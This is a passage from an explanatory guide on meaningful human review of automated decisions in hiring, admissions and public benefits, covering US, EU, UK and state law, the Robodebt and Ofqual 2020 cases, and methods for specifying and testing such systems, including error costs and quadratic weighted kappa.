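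The memorandum could also be clearer about how much the official has to read. She is supposed to consider the entire application and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. But agencies are also supposed to establish the tool's accuracy through sampling and quality assurance "sufficient to support the official's reliance", and an official who reads everything has little need to rely on the tool. An agency might take the sampling requirement to mean that officials can trust a summary once samples show that such summaries are usually right. Sampling would be reasonable quality control, but trusting a summary because of it wouldn't be an independent review of the applicant.

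### What documented review saves an agency

An agency can take even résumé screening or ranking out of the high-impact category if it can document that its officials review the record independently. Once it notifies its Chief AI Officer in writing, it no longer has to follow M-25-21's minimum practices for that use, including testing before deployment. OPM provides an optional template for the notice, with blanks for the facts of the workflow and a checkbox for the conclusion.

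The agency must still verify, before deployment and periodically afterwards, that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly, that applicants with disabilities can use the process, that only authorised tools handle applicant data, that an auditor could reconstruct each hiring action, and that rejected applicants can ask for reconsideration. None of these five checks requires the agency to count how many qualified applicants the tool would reject. Federal rules on validating selection methods also still apply.

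The case for this arrangement is that it gives agencies more reason to pay for the hours real review takes, because such review reduces their duties. If an official reads the whole application and would have reached the same result without the tool, most of the tool's errors should never affect an applicant, and the full set of practices would add paperwork for little extra protection. Under the memorandum, nominal review does not reduce these duties. Many of the employers who spoke to the ICO had mistaken nominal review for real review.

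The objection is that the agency judges its own workflow. The agency also wants the time savings, since current policy is to cut average hiring time to 80 days. OMB provides some checks besides the published summary. The Chief AI Officer can overrule a determination at any time and must give the determination to OMB on request. But the Chief AI Officer works for the agency and is expected to promote AI adoption, and no one outside the agency has to look at any of the applications.

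Under the model text, an agency promises to revisit its determination if testing or audits show that the review isn't working as documented. But an agency that has left the high-impact category no longer has to do the testing that M-25-21 requires, so it may never get such results. This seems the more serious objection. OPM's standard for review is good, but an agency can meet it by describing what its officials will do. It could test whether they would "reach the same result" from the source documents by having some of them decide a sample of applications without the AI output and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who had it, but the memorandum doesn't call for this.

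### What an overseer must be able to do under the EU AI Act

Good human review doesn't take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category. An employer with careful recruiters has the same duties under the Act as any other employer, so it can't avoid them by exaggerating how careful its recruiters are.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

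- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations to a human decision-maker;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These requirements affect the design of ordinary office software. An admissions reader can't override a suggested score if accepting it is the only way to close the file. She also can't interpret a score of "72" if the screen doesn't show whether it is a percentile or a probability. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify them for the university or employer to put in place.

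However, Article 14 deals with what overseers are able to do, and an overseer may have all of these abilities but seldom use them. The article also doesn't require anyone to look at each case. For some uses, a person on the loop, who watches a dashboard and can stop the system, might satisfy it.

### When a score is already the decision

The AI Act's oversight duties don't start until December 2027, but data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to a comparison of EU and UK recruitment rules by the law firm Ropes & Gray, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

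An organisation might try to stay outside Article 22 by having a person act on a score that software produced. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a woman's probability of repaying her debts, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

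The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a lender, "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

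The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning extends fairly naturally to hiring. A vendor that scores job applicants for employers may be making automated decisions itself if the employers nearly always reject people with low scores. An employer can't assume it is safe merely because a manager sends the rejections.

It is much less clear how strongly a reviewer must draw on a score before the score counts as the decision, because the court gave no percentage. The rate at which reviewers overrule the tool is an ambiguous measure of this. If a tool is right in 98 of 100 cases, a careful reviewer who makes no mistakes will agree with it 98 times, and one who approves everything will agree 100 times, so their rates barely differ. To tell them apart, an organisation needs cases in which it knows the tool is wrong.

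### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or doesn't qualify. The ICO consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026.

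Ropes & Gray gives the example of a tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and presents the hiring manager with the ten candidates it considers best. She glances at the list and invites all ten to interview. The firm considers this likely to be automated decision-making under both EU and UK law. It also warns that a tool can start making automated decisions as its functions expand. An employer might buy software to highlight relevant experience and two years later switch on a feature that hides the weakest applications, though the file may still describe the product as decision support.

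The UK has made solely automated decisions easier to justify. An organisation can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for processing personal data, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions are tighter for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. If a UK employer uses only ordinary data and finds that its human review isn't meaningful, it may be able to keep using the system, but it needs to set up these safeguards. An EU employer in the same position would have to meet one of the three exceptions. Consent is a difficult exception to use in recruitment because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse freely.

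### California's three conditions and its rule on dismissal

California regulates automated decision-making technology under its consumer privacy law, which applies mainly to larger businesses. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those on employment and education. Under the regulations, a human reviewer must understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). Businesses must bring existing uses into compliance by 1 January 2027.

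A business that meets California's conditions can avoid duties, as an agency can under OPM's memorandum. The law firm ZwillGen points out that California's definition of the technology excludes systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. Otherwise, the business has to notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Much as with federal agencies, the rule gives businesses a reason to provide real review but leaves them to judge at first whether they have done so.

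The exclusion does not affect California's separate rules against employment discrimination. Those rules apply even if a tool only facilitates a human decision, according to a comparison of state laws in the National Law Review.

A newer law, SB 947, covers existing employees. Enacted on 30 September 2026 and in force from 1 July 2027, it forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use evidence such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses.

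The reviewer may also use the same data as the system, which could weaken the check. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded long idle periods. A manager opens the scanner log, sees the idle periods and confirms the recommendation. If the scanner recorded them because its battery was failing, he has confirmed an error. Talking to her supervisor might have revealed the problem, but the law seems to let the employer choose which evidence to use.

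### Colorado's review after the decision

In Colorado, the main right to human review arises after a decision has gone against someone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, public benefits and several other areas. It covers technology that *materially influences* a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The organisation must give notice that it uses such technology and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describe the technology's role. The person can then request *meaningful human review*.

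The bill defines that term in unusual detail. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must consider the relevant primary evidence available. She must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of input and the principal factors behind it. She must also not "default to the system output". This last condition matters most, but an organisation can't use a job description or training certificate to establish that the reviewer meets it.

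The right to review is weaker than the definition because an organisation has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the bill doesn't define. Universities covered by the federal student privacy law can use their existing procedures for correcting and appealing records. The bill also excludes fraud-prevention technology, so a future system like Michigan's MiDAS might fall outside it. Colorado's original AI law would have imposed duties of care and required risk assessments for high-risk systems. The legislature replaced these mainly with notices (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so the new law helps rejected applicants more than it helps anyone trying to find errors before a system goes into use.

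Colorado's attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and must adopt final ones by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft would make human review a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. Regulators have also asked the public which of two tests should determine whether a tool is regulated. Fisher Phillips (2026), which advises employers, expects the choice to decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered.

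Enforcement may start after the duties take effect. The federal Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against Colorado's original law in April 2026. On 27 April, Legal 500 reports, the court approved an agreed order that also covers the law replacing it. The plaintiff has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general can't investigate or pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

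If Colorado adopts its rules in late December and the court decides in March, an employer that ignores a request for review in January will probably face no action under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue. The law will remain valid during that time, and people can still sue under existing discrimination law.

### What the tests have in common

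Most of these tests require that the reviewer can see more than the output. OPM expects officials to consider the whole application, Colorado requires primary evidence, and California requires other relevant information. This is the most basic condition, because a reviewer who sees only a score can tell whether it looks plausible but not whether it is wrong.

The reviewer also has to be competent, which means knowing both the tool and the subject. An experienced admissions officer may misread a score, and an engineer who understands the score may know nothing about transcripts. Colorado requires training in how to conduct the review, while OPM refers only to an "authorized" or "appropriate" official.

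Article 14 and the California and Colorado conditions all include authority to change the result, but formal authority may mean little in practice. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, compares a reviewer who has the time and support to disagree with one who can technically reject an output but must clear several hundred items by the end of the day. An employer that counts each override against a recruiter's productivity also takes away some of her authority, even if its rules still allow her to override.

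The reviewer should also record her reasons. OPM puts the most weight on this, since the file has to show that the official's judgement supplied the justification. An approval log alone may not show what information the reviewer had or why she agreed, as the Mondaq article also points out. A useful entry refers to something in the application, such as the seven months of experience in the earlier example. Even a specific entry doesn't prove that the judgement was hers, because a reviewer can paste in reasons written by a language model.

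None of these laws or rules sets a minimum time for a review, although all the other elements depend on the reviewer having enough time. In the earlier example, 240 of 1,000 applications pass the screen. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each needs 40 hours. With one eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but probably not an essay, a transcript and two letters. An organisation can do this calculation before it buys a system, and if the hours aren't in the budget, the planned review won't happen.

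### Three workflows

The table compares three ways of handling 1,000 applications and gives the likely result under each test, assuming that the rule applies to the organisation. In the first, a tool summarises each application with links to the source documents, and a person decides. In the second, a tool ranks all the applications and a person carefully reads the top 50. In the third, software rejects applicants automatically and a person hears any appeals.

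| Test | Summary with links | Ranked list, top 50 read | Automatic rejection with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM's principal basis | Not high-impact if the official reviews the record | High-impact | High-impact |
| GDPR Article 22 | Outside, if a person really decides | Probably applies to the 950 | Applies; needs an exception |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Outside, if involvement is meaningful | Probably apply to the 950 | Apply; most legal grounds allowed, with safeguards |
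| California's privacy regulations | Outside, if the reviewer meets the conditions | Probably apply to the 950 | Apply; a human appeal can remove the duty to offer an opt-out |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Exempt, if the tool draws no inference that influences the result | Applies | Applies; review on request |

The table omits the AI Act because Article 14 applies to any high-risk system, regardless of how the review works. A ranking or rejection tool would almost certainly be high-risk, and a summary tool might be.

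A summary supports human oversight best, but only if the reviewer opens the documents. Links let her check each statement in the summary, but they don't point to facts the tool left out. Under OPM's approach, an official who reads only the summary has made the tool the principal basis for the decision. Colorado's exemption depends more on what the tool produces. It covers a tool that only organises information for human review, but a line such as "does not appear to meet the experience requirement" is arguably a classification, so the exemption may not cover a tool that produces such lines.

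The ranked list is harder to judge. The review of the top 50 may be excellent, but the other 950 applicants get no review because of their rank. An employer could argue that it made no decision about number 51 and simply filled its interview slots first. That argument is difficult to sustain in the EU, because the Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly. Colorado lists ranking among the ways a tool can materially influence a decision, so the rejected applicants could ask for human review. If hundreds did, the employer might well say that reviewing them all was not commercially reasonable.

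The employer could have staff read every application and use the ranking only to set the order. At five minutes an application, that takes about 83 hours instead of just over four. Reading only a random sample from below the cut-off would help the employer estimate the ranking's errors, but wouldn't give the rest of the 950 a human decision.

With automatic rejection, nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect. An appeal is a safeguard for the people affected, but it doesn't make the original decision a human one. The person who hears the appeal also has to meet the conditions for real review, and simply looking up the score and confirming it doesn't meet them.

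An appeals process also corrects errors only for people who appeal. The screen in the earlier example rejected 760 applicants, 40 of them qualified. If one in ten rejected applicants appeals, whether qualified or not, the office will hear 76 appeals, four of them from qualified people. Even a reviewer who decides every appeal correctly will leave 36 qualified applicants rejected.

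## Deciding what the system is for and what it must achieve

An office should decide before it runs any test whether it can accept 36 wrongly rejected applicants out of 200, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever number the test produces. The work therefore starts with a written specification that states the decision and the law behind it, what the software estimates, how well people do the job now, how bad each kind of error is, and which results would stop the project. An office can record much of this in Canada's impact assessment or the one OMB requires.

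### The decision and the law behind it

Australia began its Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures were annual. The Department of Human Services spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and used the average as evidence of what the person had earned in each one.

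Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and correctly reports an income of zero. She then finds a job paying $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight.

Testers could easily have missed the problem by checking only that the program divided the annual figure correctly. Comparing its results with real payslips would have exposed the errors, provided the sample included enough people with irregular work, but it would not have shown whether averaging was lawful. Averaging did not comply with the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.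 Even if averages had been right for 95 percent of people, the department would have had no lawful basis for raising a debt on an average alone.

The Department of Social Services did obtain legal advice, in November 2014, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", but the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that anyone passed this on at the time (LSJ, *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*). *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that the department's lawyers sought advice to justify averaging in September 2017, when people were already questioning whether it was lawful. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. A later government put the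 number of victims at more than 500,000 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would be useful in any organisation's specification. A new proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law and attach any legal advice on the question. The agency should document its assumptions and where its data came from. If it decides not to finalise draft legal advice, it should record the reasons within three months of receiving the draft. The deadline matters because unwelcome advice is much easier to ignore while it remains a draft. The Commission also recommended consulting frontline staff, who in the case of Robodebt presumably knew that many people on benefits earn different amounts each fortnight.

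### The quantity the software estimates

Like the Jobindex recommender, most software estimates a stand-in for what the organisation cares about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from hiring. Employers want to know who will do the job well, but developers have instead predicted sales representatives' number of sales, whether flight attendants stay for a year, and clients' ratings of tutors. A tutor who marks generously may get excellent ratings, and a model that predicts those ratings perfectly will favour her.

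*Validity* is the degree to which evidence shows that a score measures or predicts what the decision is meant to be based on. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about validity to discuss before deciding whether to build a tool at all. It helps to define what the score should measure or predict in terms a person could check. For example, "applicant quality" cannot be checked, so a better definition would be "whether three senior readers with the whole file would find that the applicant meets the criteria", which can be checked with some work.

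### How Ofqual calculated grades in 2020

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades in 2020 after the government cancelled exams because of Covid-19. Ministers wanted each student to get the grade she would most likely have achieved, and the national distribution of grades to be similar to other years. A method can produce a similar national distribution while giving many students the wrong grade.

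Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked their students in each subject. These grades would have raised the share of A-level entries awarded an A*, the top grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but replaced the grades with calculated ones, except for small groups.

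It illustrated the calculation with a school that had 35 students taking one A-level subject. For grade B or better, the steps were:

1. Look up the school's record. In 2017 to 2019, 42.7 percent of its students in the subject got a B or better.
2. Divide students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE results (GCSEs are exams that students take at about 16) and record how each band did at A-level. In the top band, 94.5 percent got a B or better, compared with 26.3 percent in the fifth.
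3. Use those national rates to predict the results of the school's past students. The prediction was 38.3 percent, so the school had done better than expected.
4. Do the same for its current students. The prediction was 43.7 percent, so they looked stronger than their predecessors.
5. Adjust the school's record for this difference.
6. Give out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
7. Shift the grade boundaries for the whole country until national results match the prediction for the subject.

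The adjustment in step 5 is

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*),

where *c* is the school's past share, *p* and *q* are the predictions for past and current students, and *r* is the share of students with usable GCSE results (the past or the current share, whichever is lower). Ofqual could match 31 of the 35 current students, so *r* was 0.89 and *P* was 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5 percent. This is 16.6 students out of 35, so the top 17 in the ranking provisionally got a B or better. The same calculation for the other grades gave three students an A* and left the student ranked 35th with no grade at all.

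Ofqual considered predicting each student's grade from her own GCSEs but decided that they were too unreliable a guide to an individual's result. It chose instead a method in which a student's grade depended on how other people at her school had done. If nobody there had got an A* in three years and the current students' GCSE results were no stronger, the formula predicted no A* grades for the school, and its best student could get one only if the national adjustment moved her up.

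When a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and past entries, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades because it had no reliable way to predict results for such small groups. But teachers tended to grade generously, so students in small classes probably gained an advantage over students in large ones.

### The test on 2019 results

Ofqual tested 11 versions of its approach by using data from earlier years to predict the 2019 grades and comparing the predictions with the real ones. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the chosen method came within one grade for more than 90 percent of students. This measure is lenient because it counts a B for a student who earned an A as a success, even if she loses a university place as a result.

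The more serious weakness was in the rankings. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their marks in the 2019 exams, which meant the test used part of the results it was meant to predict. It therefore left out the ranking mistakes that teachers could make in 2020. In the example school, the student ranked 17th gets a B and the student ranked 18th gets a C. If a teacher puts them the wrong way round, both get the wrong grade, even though the school's overall results stay the same.

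Ofqual described tied marks as the only limitation of this substitution, but acknowledged elsewhere that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings. It could have shuffled some neighbouring students in the 2019 order to see how quickly accuracy fell as the rankings became less accurate, although this wouldn't have measured how good teachers' rankings were.

Ofqual compared the model with a human baseline and found that its accuracy was similar to the probability that an ordinary examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's. But an examiner reads the student's work, and the model was tested with perfect rankings of students, which raised its measured accuracy. The most important comparison in 2020 was with the teachers' own grades, and Ofqual said it had no equivalent data for testing those.

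Ofqual published the model on 13 August 2020, the day A-level results came out. After a public outcry, it gave students the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Many of the objections were to basing students' grades on their school's past results, so a better accuracy figure would not have resolved them. Nobody can know how accurate the calculated grades were, because the students never sat the exams.

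### Should predictions about individuals drive decisions?

Wang and colleagues argue for a presumption against using one category of these systems, which they call *predictive optimization*. Systems in this category use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and a decision about that person is then based on the prediction. For example, a college might predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. The definition excludes fixed test-score cut-offs and models trained to imitate admissions officers. It would also exclude a language model that scores essays against a rubric, and Robodebt, which applied simple arithmetic to past income.

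The researchers searched 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They studied eight in detail, including HireVue's predictions of job performance and EAB Navigate's predictions of which students will drop out. They raised seven objections and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case, though much of it was circumstantial because companies disclose little.

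Several of the objections concern accuracy. HireVue reported AUC values between 0.68 and 0.81 for its models. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good performer above a randomly chosen poor one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. HireVue trains its models on people the employer has already hired, so the data contain little information about the applicants the employer rejected. A tool may also be less accurate in other settings than its vendor reports. The health technology company Epic claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a later study measured 0.63.

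Another objection is that even a very accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring won't keep her. A scholarship committee that picks the applicants with the highest predicted grades may give its money to people who would have done just as well without it. To find out whom the money helps, the committee would need to compare similar students who did and didn't receive it.

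Wang and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof, with a higher bar where the stakes are severe or people have little choice. They suggest alternatives such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they no longer call these systems "presumptively illegitimate" but say the systems fail on their own terms.

People also predict badly. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, covering 56 years of research on clinicians' judgement and statistical prediction, which found that the statistical methods did modestly better overall. In England, almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day, and the country's teachers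 as a group nearly doubled the number of A*s.

This reply is persuasive about accuracy, but it supports simple formulas at least as much as machine learning. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 inputs. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice also matched COMPAS. The reply also doesn't help a committee that needs to know whom a scholarship would benefit, or an applicant who wants to contest a prediction. It does mean that an organisation needs its own staff's error rate to compare with the system's.

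### Measuring the existing process

The simplest way to set a baseline is to give the same past files to two readers who can't see each other's decisions. If they disagree on 15 percent of the files, software that gives a yes or no can match only one of them on each of those files, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 92.5 percent. If a vendor claims 97 percent agreement with human readers, the office should ask which readers and files the vendor used.

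When two readers disagree about a file, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. The office therefore needs a better reference answer, such as one from a panel of senior staff who discuss each file. It can then count false rejections by the ordinary readers and by the software on the same files. It should also record how long each reading takes, because saving time is often the main reason for buying the software.

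### Putting a price on each error

The screen in the earlier example made 40 false rejections and 80 false acceptances among 1,000 applicants. Suppose a stricter screen makes 60 false rejections and 20 false acceptances, which raises accuracy from 88 to 92 percent. If a false rejection is *r* times as bad as a false acceptance, the total harm from errors is 40*r* + 80 for the first screen and 60*r* + 20 for the second. The first screen is better when *r* is greater than 3.

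The same ratio can set the cut-off if the software gives a trustworthy probability that an applicant is qualified. The office should pass anyone whose probability is above 1/(1 + *r*). If a false rejection is ten times as bad as a false pass, it should pass everyone with more than about a 9 percent chance of being qualified.

Choosing *r* is a value judgement, and the organisation has a reason to choose a low number because most of the harm from a false rejection falls on the applicant. Robodebt's designers expected the scheme to save money. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". It would be sensible to ask applicants or claimants how an error would harm them before choosing *r*.

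### Pass marks and the power to refuse

A *pass mark* is the lowest test result at which the organisation may use the system. The organisation sets it in writing before testing. The human baseline is a natural starting point, but matching it isn't always enough, because a mistake in the software affects more people than one careless reader's mistake.

The organisation also needs to name someone who can refuse deployment and who isn't responsible for delivering the savings. The Robodebt commissioner described how far public servants would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings, in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A project manager whose budget already assumes the software works is in a similar position. If a senior official can overrule a refusal, the specification should require that official to give written reasons.

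### A specification for a scholarship screen

A hypothetical university scholarship attracts 3,000 applications a year. Two staff members read each application and decide whether it meets the published criteria. If both say no, the university rejects it. If they disagree, three senior readers decide. The university wants to replace the second reader with software.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
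| Purpose | Save up to 500 hours a year of second readings, at ten minutes each |
| Legal basis | The scholarship's deed requires staff to read every application, so one person still reads each file in full |
| What the software estimates | Whether the three senior readers would find that the applicant meets the criteria; it does not predict university grades |
| Baseline | On 500 past files, two readers disagreed about 70 (14%). The senior readers found 200 applicants eligible. A single reader turned down 24 of these on average (12%), and both readers turned down 6 (3%) |
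| Price of errors | One false rejection counts as much as ten unnecessary readings by the senior panel |
| Maximum false rejection rate | 10% for the software alone; it may reject no more than 11 of the 200 eligible applicants in the test |
| Maximum gap between groups | 5 percentage points between any two groups' false rejection rates, with at least 200 eligible files per group |
| Minimum reviewer detection rate | 70%; readers must catch at least 80 of 100 *seeded errors* (known wrong outputs that testers place among ordinary cases) |
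| Workload limit | No more than 100 of the 500 test files may go to the senior readers |
| Who may refuse | The registrar, who has no savings target for the project |
| Stopping rule | Any missed pass mark blocks deployment. The team may fix the software and test it once more on new files; a second failure ends the project. After launch, the registrar suspends the software if five or more of 100 randomly chosen rejected files prove eligible, or if the vendor changes the model without a new test |

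Test results have to be better than the limits because a sample gives only an estimate of the true rate. Eleven false rejections out of 200 is 5.5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval reaches 9.6 percent, and a twelfth false rejection would push its upper end past 10 percent. If readers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, the interval for their detection rate starts at about 71 percent.

The workload limit is needed because software that passed everybody would never wrongly reject anyone, but it would save readers no work. The two main limits together determine how many eligible applicants the university loses. If the software wrongly rejects 10 percent of eligible applicants and readers miss 30 percent of those errors, the university loses 3 percent of eligible applicants, the same share as with two human readers.

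## Testing accuracy, consistency and relevance on past cases

The scholarship screen is allowed to wrongly reject at most 11 of 200 eligible applicants. The university can check whether the software stays within that limit by running it on old applications, where a mistake harms nobody. The same test can measure *reliability*, which is how consistently a case gets the same score across raters, runs and model versions. But software can match the staff's judgement and give the same answer every time while measuring something irrelevant, so the university needs separate evidence of validity.

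### The procedure

1. Set aside a random sample of past files before anyone trains a model or writes a prompt. Nobody on the project may use this *held-out* sample until the test.
2. Ask at least two trained readers to judge every file separately, without seeing the software's output or the original decision. A senior panel settles disagreements.
3. Fix the model version, the prompt, the settings and the cut-off in writing.
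4. Run the software and count its false rejections and false acceptances against the readers' answers.
5. Open every file it got wrong, and sort the errors by type and likely cause.
6. Run the same files again with nothing changed, and count how many outcomes differ.

The sample has to be new to the software because a team can keep adjusting a prompt until it gives the right answers on any set of files. The result on those files is then weak evidence of how well the software will handle the next applicant.

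The 500 files behind the scholarship's baseline can serve as the test sample, provided the people writing the prompt haven't seen them. However, the specification allows a second attempt on new files, which would also need labels. At ten minutes a reading, two ordinary readers and three senior ones would need about 417 hours in total to label another 500 files, while the software is supposed to save at most 500 hours a year. A smaller sample would take less time to label but give a less precise estimate of the error rate. With only 50 eligible applicants in the sample, a single false rejection would push the upper end of the confidence interval past the 10 percent limit.

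Files should come from the most recent cycle, since applicants now write differently from those of a few years ago. Removing personal details, as Syracuse did, protects past applicants, but testers then can't check whether a name or address changes the output. Kupor advises federal agencies to pay particular attention to determinations that would remove an applicant from consideration, which is a good reason to include extra borderline files. The tester then has to weight the results by each group's share of all files. Suppose 600 of 3,000 files are borderline, and the software gets 10 percent of those wrong but only 1 percent of the rest. A sample with equal numbers of each would show an error rate of 5.5 percent before weighting, while the rate across all 3,000 files is 2.8 percent.

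Sorting the errors by type of application can change the conclusion of a test. If the scholarship software wrongly rejects 9 of the 200 eligible applicants in the sample, it passes. But suppose only ten of the 200 sent scanned transcripts, and four of the nine errors were in that group. The software then wrongly rejects 40% of eligible applicants who send scans, and the university should fix this or have a person review all scanned transcripts.

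When testing a tool that extracts information, the office has to decide what counts as one case, such as a single grade or a whole transcript. Syracuse's software converts applicants' grades to a uniform scale, according to Higher Ed Dive. If such a tool reads 99 percent of grades correctly and each transcript has 30 grades, about a quarter of transcripts will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent.

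### Why past decisions are a flawed answer key

Checking the software against the decisions the office made at the time would be much cheaper than labelling the cases, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

Say a university admitted 1,000 of 5,000 applicants. The software would have turned down 100 of the people admitted, and the university can look up how those 100 did in their courses. The software would also have admitted 300 of the 4,000 people the university rejected, but these 300 have no grades there. If the tester counts them all as errors, the software's score falls when it finds good applicants the staff missed and rises when it repeats a wrongful rejection. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because the earlier decision determined which cases have a known outcome.

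New readers can reassess whether a rejected applicant met the published criteria, but they can't tell how she would have performed. To estimate that, an organisation needs outcome data from elsewhere, such as graduation records from the universities where rejected applicants later enrolled. It could also admit a few applicants at random from just below the cut-off and follow their progress. A benefits agency has an easier option, since it can review a random sample of the claims its software did not flag.

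### Quadratic weighted kappa

When a tool gives scores, the usual first question is how closely they match a human reader's. The percentage of identical scores is a crude measure, because it treats a difference of one point like a difference of five and gives credit for matches that arise by chance. *Quadratic weighted kappa*, a common measure in essay scoring, corrects for both:

*κ* = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)².

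Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of files to which the reader gave score *i* and the software gave score *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is the reader's total for *i* times the software's total for *j*, divided by the number of files. The scale has *k* points, and the weight *w* grows with the square of the difference between the two scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

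In this invented example, a reader and a program each score 100 files from 1 to 4:

| Reader's score | Software: 1 | Software: 2 | Software: 3 | Software: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 42 | 18 | 20 | 100 |

The divisor (*k* − 1)² appears in both sums and cancels. The observed squared differences add up to 12, because 12 files differ by one point. The squared differences expected by chance add up to 210. Kappa is therefore 1 − 12/210, or 0.943, which most people would call excellent.

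But if applicants need a 3 to pass, the software has rejected 12 of the 50 people whom the reader passed, or 24 percent. All its errors fall at the pass mark, where they change the outcome. A second program might give a 3 to 12 files that the reader scored 4, and otherwise agree with her. Its kappa would be slightly lower, at 0.935, so an office that chose on kappa alone would buy the first program, even though the second rejects nobody whom the reader passed.

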